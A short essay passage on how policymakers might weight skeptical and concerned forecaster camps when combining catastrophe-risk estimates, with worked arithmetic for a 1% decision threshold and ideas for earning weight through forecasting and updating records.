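Policymakers often want one number because they have to make one decision. If the expected benefit of a safety measure is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, they need a mean of the camps' forecasts, weighting each camp by the chance that its view is right. Someone who gives the skeptics a weight of 90% gets 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%.

Few policymakers will know what weights to use, but organisers can work backwards from the decision. Suppose a minister would support a costly measure if the risk were above 1%. If w is the concerned camp's weight, the weighted mean reaches 1% when

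20w + 0.12(1 − w) = 1,

so w is about 0.044. The minister doesn't have to decide whether the risk is 1.7% or 10%. They only have to decide whether the concerned camp has more than about a 4.4% chance of being right.

This could give alarming forecasts too much influence. A camp certain of catastrophe would need a weight of only 0.9% to reach the same threshold, and almost any camp could claim that much, so a camp should have to earn even a small weight. One way to earn it is through its record on resolved questions, though so far that record hardly separates the superforecasters from the experts. Another could be its record of updating. A camp whose members changed their forecasts as promised when their own cruxes resolved would deserve more weight than one whose members explained the events away.
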